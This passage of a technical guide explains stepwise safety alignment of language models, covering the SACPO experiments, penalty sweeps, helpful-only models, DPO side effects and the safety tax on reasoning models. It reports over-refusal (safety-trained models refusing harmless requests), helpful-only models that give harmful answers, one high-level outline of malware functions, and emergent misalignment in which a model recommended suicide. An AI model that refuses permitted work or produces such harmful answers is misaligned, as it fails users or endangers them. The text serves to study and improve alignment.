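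The exponential comes from one step of the proof. The policy that the developer trains is $\hat\pi$, but Wachi and colleagues express the bound as an average over the responses of the ideal policy $\pi^*$. Converting between the two requires the ratio $\hat\pi/\pi^*$, which depends exponentially on the score error divided by $\beta$. Latham and Moharrami skip the conversion. If the estimated safety score is within $\varepsilon_g$ of the truth for every response, and the reward within $\varepsilon_r$, then after $T$ rounds of their search for the multiplier the safety shortfall is at most

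$$\varepsilon_g + \frac{\hat L\,R_{\max}}{T+1}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the multiplier and $\hat L$ measures how quickly the average safety score can change with it. The loss of regularised reward is at most $\min\{2\varepsilon_r,\ \varepsilon_r^2/2\beta\} + R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_g$. With errors of 0.1 the safety shortfall approaches 0.1 at any $\beta$, and the loss of reward vanishes with perfect scores.

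These bounds require a limit on the error for every possible response, whereas Wachi and colleagues need accuracy mainly on the responses that the ideal policy is likely to produce. Latham and Moharrami also assume that the developer can compute averages under the optimal policy exactly. That can be practical for a fixed list of candidate responses, but they acknowledge that it is a substantial assumption for unrestricted text generation. Both analyses describe the exact optimum for the estimated scores, so they don't include the additional error that arises when a network cannot represent that optimum.

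## Running the first step: training for helpfulness

The first step turns a supervised fine-tuned model into the helpful model $\pi_r$, which serves as the reference model for the safety step. The developer must choose the data, the loss, the KL penalty $\beta$ and the stopping point, roughly in that order.

### Data and loss

DPO trains on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and developers usually sample both from the starting model. KTO can use these pairs too, if a developer labels the better response desirable and the worse one undesirable. It can also use judgments of single responses, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from a product's users. Developers can rarely turn these single judgments into pairs for DPO, because most prompts have just one judged response.

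For this reason, Wachi and colleagues have the developer choose a loss that fits the helpfulness dataset, then do the same for the safety step. The two datasets need not contain the same type of data, so a company could train for helpfulness on user clicks and for safety on pairs that specialists have ranked.

The helpfulness data also affect how unsafe the helpful model becomes. A developer could leave out the pairs in which the more helpful answer is the harmful one and keep those that compare two safe answers. The helpful model would then probably be safer, but the dataset would be smaller, and the model's answers to dangerous requests would depend on how it generalises from other prompts.

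### The penalty and the stopping point

In their main experiment, Wachi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for helpfulness training and varied only the second-step penalty, so their results do not show how another $\beta$ would have changed the helpful model. The value of $\beta$ also determines which $\lambda$ a given second-step penalty corresponds to. With $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of 0.1 corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, and one of 0.01 to $\lambda = 10$.

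In theory, $\beta = 0.1$ allows training to change the model a great deal, since a reward gap of 1 shifts the odds between two responses by a factor of about 22,000. A short training run is unlikely to change the network that much, so the learning rate and the number of passes over the data probably limit the change as much as $\beta$ does.

A falling training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. Most pairs have only one preference label, so the DPO loss on them keeps falling as long as the policy raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, even when people would disagree about which is better. The usual safeguard is to hold out some pairs and stop when the loss on them no longer improves. Wachi and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs (passes over the data), three in the main experiment and two in their smaller runs.

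### The SACPO experiment

The main experiment started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which Dai and colleagues also used. The model is a competent conversational assistant that gives both harmless and harmful answers. The training data were more than 30,000 expert comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Because each pair is ranked for both helpfulness and safety, the two steps used the same records, and the main experiment did not test what happens when the steps use different prompts.

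Each step ran for three epochs at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, on texts of at most 512 tokens (word fragments), and took about an hour on eight Nvidia A100 processors. Going by the batch sizes, each step updated the weights only about 350 times, if all eight processors shared each batch.

Wachi and colleagues trained four sequences. Three put helpfulness first, with $\beta = 0.1$: DPO for both steps, DPO followed by KTO, and KTO followed by DPO. The fourth used DPO for both steps but put safety first, with $\beta = 0.01$. They ran each sequence at second-step penalties of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, producing sixteen two-step models, and also averaged the weights of some models after training. For comparison they used Dai and colleagues' three published models, beaver-7b v1.0 to v3.0. The v1.0 model was trained on the same data as the SACPO models, while v2.0 and v3.0 also used data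 from further rounds of collection.

GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, compared the tested model's answer to each prompt with that of the starting model, Alpaca-7B, and scored both out of ten. The win rate is how often the tested model scored higher, so 0.5 means parity. The helpfulness test used 129 benign prompts from AlpacaEval, a public set of test instructions. The safety test used 83 red-team prompts, written by people to provoke harmful answers, from the Safe RLHF work.

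Dai and colleagues had used the same red-team prompts for both scores. Wachi and colleagues used different prompts for each because, in early trials, GPT-4 rated safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers did. A win rate measures only the difference from the starting model, so a model that scores 0.5 on safety can still give many harmful answers.

### What helpfulness training did

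| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Safety win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B (starting model) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| DPO for helpfulness, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.792 ± 0.004 | 0.490 ± 0.009 |
| KTO for helpfulness, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.678 ± 0.009 | 0.458 ± 0.002 |
| Safe RLHF, beaver-7b v1.0 | 0.596 ± 0.013 | 0.692 ± 0.006 |

One step of DPO produced a much more helpful model than Safe RLHF did, as expected, since this step ignores safety. KTO improved helpfulness less. However, KTO is designed for single verdicts and PKU-SafeRLHF comes in pairs, so this comparison doesn't favour KTO or reflect the situation of a developer who has only single verdicts.

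The ± figures are standard deviations over three rounds of judging, so they don't include variation from the choice of prompts. With 83 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.055, so safety win rates of 0.490 and 0.458 are not clear evidence that safety fell. The helpfulness gains are far too large to be explained by chance.

In one published sample, Alpaca-7B was asked how to write a computer virus and listed the skills required. The DPO model also outlined programs that spread between computers, overload a network, or search for private data and transmit it. Its answer is more complete, and so more helpful by the annotators' criteria, but it is also more harmful.

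In two smaller runs, training for helpfulness raised helpfulness, but Wachi and colleagues report that harmlessness fell significantly. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 100,000 random samples from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's preference dataset, and then ran DPO on a part of the dataset that covers only helpfulness. In the other, they ran the first step on Pythia-6.9b, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, with PKU-SafeRLHF data and $\beta = 0.05$.

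The paper does not explain why Alpaca-7B's safety fell so little. The model may have had little safety to lose, since crowdworkers had flagged about half of its answers as harmful in the Safe RLHF evaluation. The Llama 2 model's fine-tuning had included harmlessness data, so it may have started out safer. For Pythia, the smaller $\beta$ allowed the model to change more, but the learning rate was only a twentieth of Alpaca-7B's.

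A developer should therefore expect the helpful model to be less safe than the model it came from. They should not release its weights publicly, and should give access only to the people who run the next step and the tests. They cannot delete it right away, because the safety step needs its probabilities for every training example and any later averaging needs its weights. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the core idea of their method can also make models less safe.

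### How laboratories build helpful-only models

Large developers build models like the one this first step produces, which they call "helpful-only" models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes one that OpenAI made from GPT-4o and used to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model malicious on unrelated topics. OpenAI first removed safety-relevant queries and refusals from the post-training data, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query. This goes further than the first step of SACPO, which rewards compliance only where annotators preferred a compliant answer.

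Wang and colleagues gave the resulting model 44 prompts that might draw out malicious or unethical answers, and 7% of its responses counted as misaligned. In about half of those, the model answered an ordinary question about a problem in the user's life by recommending suicide and giving instructions. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The researchers think the effects of training the model to comply with harmful requests spread to situations where nobody had asked for harm.

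Further training could make this worse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only model on some harmless datasets written by people, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times its earlier level, although the bad answers stayed mostly within the same few areas. Synthetic datasets of correct advice left the score about the same or lowered it. They do not know whether other slightly misaligned models behave this way, so a developer who adds ordinary instruction training between the two steps should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

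The choice of algorithm for the next step may also matter. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader designed to reward wrong answers. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They saw no such difference after fine-tuning the two versions of GPT-4o on fixed sets of wrong answers. They hypothesize that the starting model matters more when training uses the model's own responses, as reinforcement learning does. If so, a faulty safety score could do more harm to a helpful-only model in a reinforcement learning step than in a DPO step on recorded pairs, but nobody has tested this for stepwise alignment.

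"Helpful-only" is a matter of degree. The o3-mini version still refused in some domains, though it was often easier to persuade than the original. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) likewise refers to "a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training". Anthropic used this variant to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and found it more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1.

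Anthropic's results for those two models show why it needs helpful-only versions. Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 fell well short of running an autonomous influence operation, while the fully trained model kept refusing. Testing only the fully trained model would have measured its refusals and revealed little about its abilities. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company called that result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

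Training for helpfulness first also gives the developer a helpfulness-only model. The best time to test it for dangerous capabilities is before the safety step, when refusals are least likely to hide them.

### Checks before the safety step

Wachi and colleagues count the chance to test after each step among the advantages of their method, since a developer can repair a bad first step without starting the whole process again. These checks are worth making:

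1. On benign prompts, the helpful model should beat the starting model by more than sampling error. The safety step tends to cost some helpfulness, so a small gain may not survive it.
2. Someone should read a sample of answers and compare their length with that of the starting model's, since the safety step will not remove a habit of padding.
3. The developer should record the safety score on red-team prompts. There is no pass mark at this stage, but without a baseline nobody can tell how much the safety step achieved.
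4. The safety tests should include ordinary questions, especially from users in distress. Red-team prompts alone could have missed the worst answers of OpenAI's helpful-only model.
5. Several sampled answers to each risky prompt should include some safe ones. At a second-step penalty of 0.1, a safety gap of 1 raises a refusal with a one-in-a-million chance to only about 2%, even at the exact optimum.

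When an automated safety score drops, someone also needs to read the flagged answers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on those models, describes a milder case. Google found that its 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests, so it trained the next generation to refuse less while still giving priority to safety. Expecting this to affect the automated safety scores, staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand. They found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, and that they centred on explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative writing. This is a developer's account of its own product, and a model with no safety training could easily produce a worse mix. Still, this kind of review can distinguish a model that has become dangerous from one that has only become less restrictive, which a single score cannot do.

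### Starting from a public aligned model

A developer can also skip the first step and start from a public aligned model, which the theory treats as the optimum for an implicit reward. This shortcut has only theoretical support, because Wachi and colleagues ran the helpfulness step themselves in all their reported experiments.

Skipping this step is reasonable when the public model already answers the developer's own prompts well, its weights are open and its licence permits the intended use. The licence can be an obstacle. Wachi and colleagues released their models under a non-commercial licence because Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF both carry one. Skipping the step also avoids the risk that extra helpfulness training will undo safety work by the model's makers, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that even ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals.

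The public model should pass the same checks as one the developer trained. Its makers have usually given it some safety training, so the developer should also count how often it refuses harmless requests. A safety step won't correct this, because it doesn't reward answering them. Without a meaningful $\beta$ to start from, the developer has to try several values for the second-step penalty and test each result. Training for helpfulness from scratch makes more sense when the application needs specialist knowledge of what a good answer looks like, or when the developer wants a helpful-only model for capability tests.

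## Running the second step: retraining for safety

To retrain the helpful model $\pi_r$ for safety, the developer:

1. makes two copies of the helpful model, freezes one as the reference model and trains the other;
2. picks a second-step penalty $\beta/\lambda$;
3. trains on the safety data with a loss that suits their format;
4. tests the result for helpfulness and for safety;
5. returns to the helpful model and repeats with other penalties, until the results range from too permissive to too cautious.

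If the safety data are pairs, with a safer response $y_s$ and a less safe one $y_u$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_s,y_u)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,m(x)\right)\right], \qquad m(x) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u\mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the safer response. Before the first update, the two copies are identical, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on every pair. If the first logged loss is far from 0.693, the developer has usually loaded the wrong reference model.

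The gradient from each pair is weighted by $(\beta/\lambda)\,\sigma(-(\beta/\lambda)\,m)$. With a penalty of 0.1, the second factor falls from 0.5 to 0.05 once the margin reaches 30. With a penalty of 0.01, it is still 0.43 at that margin, so training keeps increasing the margin on pairs that the model already orders correctly. The first factor is also smaller, but Wachi and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales gradients and so largely cancels the effect of that difference.

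Every run in the sweep should start from $\pi_r$. If the developer instead continues from the previous run's model and uses it as the new reference, the multipliers add, so two exact steps at $\lambda = 1$ give the optimum for $\lambda = 2$.

### Why the multiplier stays fixed during a run

Safe RLHF adjusts $\lambda$ during training, and SACPO could in principle do the same. Wachi and colleagues decided against it because each adjustment requires an estimate of the current policy's safety, and such estimates are noisy for open-ended text. With their 83 red-team prompts, a safety win rate of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, so an update rule would often change $\lambda$ because of chance variation. Each adjustment would also require more training and another evaluation, and the adjustments would have to happen in sequence. Testing four fixed values takes four one-hour runs, which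 a developer with enough hardware can do in parallel.

Safe RLHF avoids part of this difficulty because its cost model scores every response sampled during training, whereas a developer using DPO has no easy way to track safety during training. A developer who already has a reliable cost model could reasonably choose the adaptive method.

### The sweep over penalties

The table gives the win rates Wachi and colleagues measured against Alpaca-7B, with helpfulness before the slash and safety after it. All runs used $\beta = 0.1$ for helpfulness training.

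| $\beta/\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | DPO, then DPO | KTO, then DPO | DPO, then KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety step | 0 | 0.792 / 0.490 | 0.678 / 0.458 | 0.792 / 0.490 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.731 / 0.572 | 0.734 / 0.676 | 0.660 / 0.524 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.722 / 0.697 | 0.681 / 0.730 | 0.556 / 0.530 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.685 / 0.805 | 0.725 / 0.789 | 0.479 / 0.491 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.627 / 0.793 | 0.595 / 0.856 | 0.498 / 0.454 |

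With DPO in both steps, most of the safety gain comes between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 4$, while helpfulness falls by about 0.05. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 lowers helpfulness by another 0.06 without improving safety. At $\lambda = 2$, the model matches Safe RLHF's beaver-7b v1.0 on safety and scores much higher on helpfulness (0.722 against 0.596).

The KTO-then-DPO models are at least as good at several settings, although their helpfulness does not fall smoothly. The dip at $\lambda = 2$ may be noise, since it is about the size of the standard error for 129 prompts (0.04). More surprisingly, the safety step raised helpfulness from 0.678 to 0.734 at $\lambda = 1$, and helpfulness also rose slightly in the smaller Pythia run. Safety rankings probably reward some general qualities of a good answer, since a model that Wachi and colleagues trained for safety alone also beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness.

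That safety-only model, trained with $\beta = 0.01$, scored 0.605 for helpfulness and 0.811 for safety. The DPO-then-DPO model at $\lambda = 10$ scored within sampling error of it, so helpfulness training seems to have had little lasting effect. The safety training may have overwritten what the network learned earlier, which is called forgetting, but the weighting alone would give much the same result, because at $\lambda = 10$ a gap of 0.1 in safety score counts as much as a gap of 1 in reward.

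In the earlier example with three responses and $\beta = 1$, annotators might find the refusal slightly safer than the safe useful answer and give the useful answer a safety score of 0.8 instead of 1. The optimal policy then gives the useful answer 3.3 times as often as the refusal at $\lambda = 1$, but refuses 64% of the time at $\lambda = 10$. Both policies are exact optima, so forgetting does not cause the increase in refusals.

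A joint training run with the same $\lambda$ could distinguish between the two explanations. If it kept much more helpfulness than the stepwise run, the second step would have destroyed helpfulness that the objective was meant to preserve. The SACPO experiments did not include such a run.

The lowest penalties in the grid can also ruin a model's answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained Llama 3.1 with DPO at several penalties, and at 0.01 the quality of its answers collapsed. The success rate of harmful prompts was then no longer a useful measure of safety, because a model that writes nonsense rarely helps an attacker. The SACPO models remained usable at 0.01, but Cherednichenko and Klypa's peak learning rate was ten times higher than SACPO's. They also found that changing the penalty did not predictably control how far DPO moved the model from the reference model. A developer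 should therefore read sample answers at each setting before trusting its safety score.

### Why a good value does not carry over

A value of $\lambda$ that works for one dataset can be far too weak or too strong for another, because the scale of the safety score depends on how consistently people label the pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 99% of annotators prefer the safer response in a pair, the two responses' scores differ by 4.6.

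Suppose a second company collects labels for the same pairs, but careless labelers flip 10% of the labels at random. Agreement falls to 89% and the gap to 2.1, although the responses are as safe as before. To reach the same policy, the company needs a $\lambda$ about 2.2 times larger.

That correction is still imperfect. The same flips shrink a gap of 1.0 only to 0.77, so a multiplier that restores the large gaps makes the small ones count about 70% too much. The helpfulness labels matter in the same way, because $\lambda$ weighs the helpfulness score against the safety score.

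The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the training recipe. In their Pythia run, Wachi and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ and a second-step penalty of 0.1, which gives a $\lambda$ of only 0.5. They still report a significant improvement in harmlessness after one pass over the data at five times the learning rate of the helpfulness step. On Alpaca-7B, $\lambda = 1$ over three passes gave a modest gain. It is safest to compare values of $\lambda$ only within one combination of model, data and learning rate, and to run a new sweep whenever one of these changes.

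### When KTO runs the safety step

KTO failed as the safety step, as the last column of the table shows. Safety never rose above 0.530, and at $\lambda = 10$ the model scored 0.498 for helpfulness and 0.454 for safety. It had lost everything it gained from helpfulness training and was no safer than before. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuited to safety alignment and leave the reasons to future work.

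One possible reason is the conversion of pairs into single labels. If both responses in a pair are harmful, the less harmful one is still labeled desirable, and KTO raises its probability, whereas DPO only raises its probability relative to the other response. PKU-SafeRLHF also records whether each response is safe, so a developer could test this explanation by running KTO on those labels instead.

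When the safety step fails this way, both scores fall as the penalty shrinks, whereas in a working step one rises as the other falls. This evidence comes from one model and one dataset, so it doesn't rule out KTO for safety data that were collected as single verdicts, but it is a good reason to try DPO first when pairs are available.

### Refusing harmless requests

A safety step can also make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The SACPO tests could not detect this well because all their helpfulness prompts were benign.

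Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on ordinary instructions and then ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the responses in each pair ranked by safety. The table shows plain averages over the eight models. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, while XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests with alarming wording. A judge model graded answers to AlpacaEval prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

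| Training | Harmful requests that succeed (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | Answer quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| Then DPO for safety | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| Then Suan for safety | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

After DPO, the Mistral model refused to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, and then repeated the refusal word for word.

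Suan, the researchers' own method, gives little weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly. It also penalises any change in the probability of each response separately, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two. Suan kept most of the safety gain and avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. The comparison favours it somewhat, since the researchers tuned its settings but ran the other methods with published defaults. The starting models also had no preference training for helpfulness, so the results show what DPO on safety pairs tends to do, but a model that has been through a real first step may behave differently.

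In the theory, a safety step with a correct score leaves the helpful model's behaviour unchanged on any prompt where all the likely answers are equally safe. Over-refusal therefore suggests that the network has learned an incorrect score, and a large $\lambda$ magnifies the error. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes the error to how networks generalise. Training a network to refuse toxic prompts also makes it more likely to refuse similar prompts, and prompts that only seem toxic are very similar to toxic ones in the network's internal geometry. In the paper's experiments, the trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of attacks but rejected over 20% of the seemingly toxic prompts. These refusals appeared early in fine-tuning, so stopping sooner is unlikely to prevent them.

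*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) divides remedies for over-refusal into those that reshape the refusal boundary during training, for instance by adding a contrastive stage before the safety step, and those that steer the model's internal activations as it answers. For stepwise alignment, the simplest change is to the data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models are more likely to refuse a harmless query the closer its meaning is to cues in the harmful training prompts. Training on harmless examples built to match those cues substantially reduced over-refusal without weakening the defence against attacks, although the paper's automatic detectors may have missed subtler cases. In DPO, each of these examples is a pair in which a useful answer is preferred to a refusal.

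### When DPO makes refusals less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a refusal from −20 to −25 and that of a harmful answer from −22 to −40. The margin has grown by 13, so the loss falls, but the refusal is now about 150 times less likely. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found in its experiments. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of preferred responses falls on held-out test data too.

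Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* how badly this can go in a safety step. They took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two responses per prompt from each. They then ran DPO with refusals preferred, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts.

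For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals. Pushing down one refusal also pushed down the other, because the network represents them similarly, and compliance gained the probability. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with a score computed from the network's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes at each token:

$$\text{CHES}(x,y^+,y^-) = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

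$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the dispreferred response. A high score predicts a large drop in the preferred response's probability. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. It also rose when they kept up to 15%. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall in refusals, but increased them less than filtering did. Refusals did not fall when the pairs came from a varied set of models and had human labels.

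This is a particular risk for a developer who skips the helpfulness step and starts from a public aligned model, since such a model often produces two refusals. Just after helpfulness training, most of a model's pairs will instead contain two harmful answers. Razin and colleagues trained separately on such pairs, and refusal rates also dropped. The least risky pairs therefore combine one clearly safe response with one clearly harmful one.

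Cherednichenko and Klypa sorted their pairs by safety, but the probability of preferred responses still fell sharply when they ran DPO on Gemma-2. Harmful requests succeeded much less often, so the damage in their experiments appeared as lower quality and extra refusals. These changes do not show up in the training loss, so developers should track the average log-probability of the preferred responses and the refusal rate on a fixed set of unsafe prompts during training.

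### Safety data that the helpful model would not write

Recorded safety pairs may contain few answers like the helpful model's own. For instance, their harmful responses may be short and vague while the model now answers at length. As Cherednichenko and Klypa point out, DPO weights a pair the same whether or not the model is likely to produce its responses. The loss on the recorded pairs can therefore fall while the model's own harmful answers hardly change. This shows up as a falling loss and a flat score on red-team prompts.

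The natural remedy is to sample new responses from $\pi_r$. But a helpful-only model rarely answers a dangerous request safely, so the developer may need to instruct it to do so and use the result as the preferred response. This keeps both responses in the pair close to the model's own style. Research on reasoning models suggests that this also reduces the damage to other abilities.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

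Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them for this first and for safety afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety training reduces reasoning accuracy. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-instruct, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. They measured reasoning accuracy as the average over three mathematics and science benchmarks, and harmfulness as the share of responses to 1,000 test prompts that a moderation model judged harmful.

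| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and eliminated only half of the harmful answers. On a second reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a science benchmark from 49.5% to 41.4%, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

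These numbers do not apply directly to SACPO, because the researchers used plain supervised fine-tuning, which has no KL penalty to protect the first objective. But in the *Suan* experiments, DPO on safety pairs lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 1 to 12 points for seven of the eight models.

Huang and colleagues called the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but later work disputes this. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of reasoning accuracy to a mismatch between the safety data, which other models generated, and the target model's own way of writing. They had the smaller s1.1-7B restate each reasoning chain and answer in its own words, then trained it on the result. Training on the original DirectRefusal data reduced its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to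 18.5%. Training on the restated data reduced it only to 48.7%, with an average safety score of 96.3% instead of 99.5%. On another dataset, STAR-1, restating recovered only 3.4 points, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies a second cause of the safety tax. Supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers updates the model on every token of a response, although only a few tokens determine whether the response is safe. The proposed method trains the model on its own responses and concentrates the updates on those few tokens.

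Other researchers limit how much the network changes. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small added component and leaves the original weights fixed. Training this component on refusal data matched the safety of full fine-tuning and kept reasoning close to its original level, even with the smallest possible component. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats the loss of ability as forgetting and also favours LoRA in a comparison that includes DPO. But Cherednichenko and Klypa used LoRA in all the runs that produced over-refusal and lower MMLU scores, so it does not always prevent these problems.

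*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers should measure safety and ability together instead of assuming that a loss of ability is unavoidable. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the quantity to measure as the change in the model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. The tax is the size of the drop, or zero if performance holds or improves. In a stepwise pipeline, the baseline is the helpful model, and the developer can compute this change at every penalty in the sweep, alongside the helpfulness and safety scores.

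## Choosing which objective goes first

In theory, the order of the two steps makes no difference, because multiplying by two exponential factors gives the same product either way. Any gap between H→S and S→H should therefore measure how far real training departs from the theory, provided both runs have the same target model, since different targets can also cause a gap.

### Matching the two orders

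A KL penalty belongs to an objective, not to a place in the sequence. Write $\beta_H$ for the penalty in the helpfulness step and $\beta_S$ for the penalty in the safety step, wherever each step comes. Both orders then aim at the same policy:

$$\pi \;\propto\; e^{\,r/\beta_H}\; e^{\,g/\beta_S}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

The multiplier on safety is $\lambda = \beta_H/\beta_S$ in both cases. A fair test has four requirements:

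1. Each objective keeps its own penalty when the steps change places.
2. Each objective also keeps its own data, loss, learning rate and number of epochs.
3. The second step always uses the output of the first as its reference model.
4. The developer repeats both orders with several random seeds, so that the gap between orders can be compared with the spread within one order.

Training a model on each objective alone is also useful, because the two-step models should fall between those two results.

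The first requirement is easy to violate. Wachi and colleagues label their runs by position, so $\beta$ is the penalty of the first step and $\beta/\lambda$ is the penalty of the second. A run labelled $\beta/\lambda = 0.01$ has a very strong safety step under H→S and a very strong helpfulness step under S→H. Runs with the same label in the two orders therefore usually have different target models.

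In the SACPO runs that used DPO for both steps, the two orders share only one setting, $\beta_H = 0.1$ and $\beta_S = 0.01$. The H→S runs fixed $\beta_H$ at 0.1 and varied $\beta_S$ over four values from 0.01 to 0.1. The S→H runs fixed $\beta_S$ at 0.01 and varied $\beta_H$ over the same four values. Wachi and colleagues do not point out this match, which comes from comparing the penalties in their tables. It also depends on correcting an apparent misprint. Their results list two S→H runs at $\beta_H = 0.05$ and none at 0.1, but their list of settings has one run at each of the four values, so the last row is probably the run at 0.1.

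With that correction, the win rates against Alpaca-7B are as follows, with helpfulness before the slash and safety after it.

| $\beta_H$ | $\beta_S$ | $\lambda$ | S→H | H→S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.672 / 0.807 | 0.627 / 0.793 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.672 / 0.738 | not run |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.638 / 0.761 | not run |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.428 / 0.696 | not run |

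In the matched pair, S→H is ahead by 0.045 on helpfulness and 0.014 on safety. Each win rate has a standard error of about 0.04, so neither gap is distinguishable from chance. However, an order effect would be hard to see at this setting, because $\lambda = 10$ leaves both models close to the one trained for safety alone (0.605 / 0.811).

Wachi and colleagues conclude that the order basically does not matter, with the S→H run at 0.01 as a noticeable exception. They did not train an H→S run with the same target, which would need a penalty of 0.01 in both steps, so the bottom row is not evidence of an order effect.

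It does show that something went wrong in training. The helpfulness step gets stronger down the table, yet helpfulness falls from 0.672 to 0.428, which is worse than the starting model. The last model's safety win rate also had a standard deviation of 0.074 between rounds of judging, compared with at most 0.012 for every other model in the results. Cherednichenko and Klypa saw answers collapse at the same penalty, and a collapse here would explain both the drop in helpfulness and the variation in safety.

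### Both orders on tool-use tasks

Plaut (2026) ran a much larger matched comparison in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. Plaut used the same $\beta$ in both steps and the model from the first step as the reference model for the second, so the theory predicts identical results for the two orders.

The experiments use ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks for agents, language models that use software tools over several steps. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores the record of the agent's actions from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one task, a user asks to increase a patient's metformin dose without stating the new dose. Before any further training, the Qwen 2.5 7B model guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness.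 After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

To build preference data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and had two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, score all 3,888 records. Two records of the same task became a training pair if their scores for the objective differed by at least 2. This gave 10,000 to 13,400 pairs for each combination of objective and evaluator.

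Plaut then ran DPO with LoRA on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4), with $\beta$ at 0.05 and 0.1 and three random seeds. Each seed split the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing. One evaluator supplied a model's training scores and the other judged its results, so the model could not gain by learning one evaluator's quirks.

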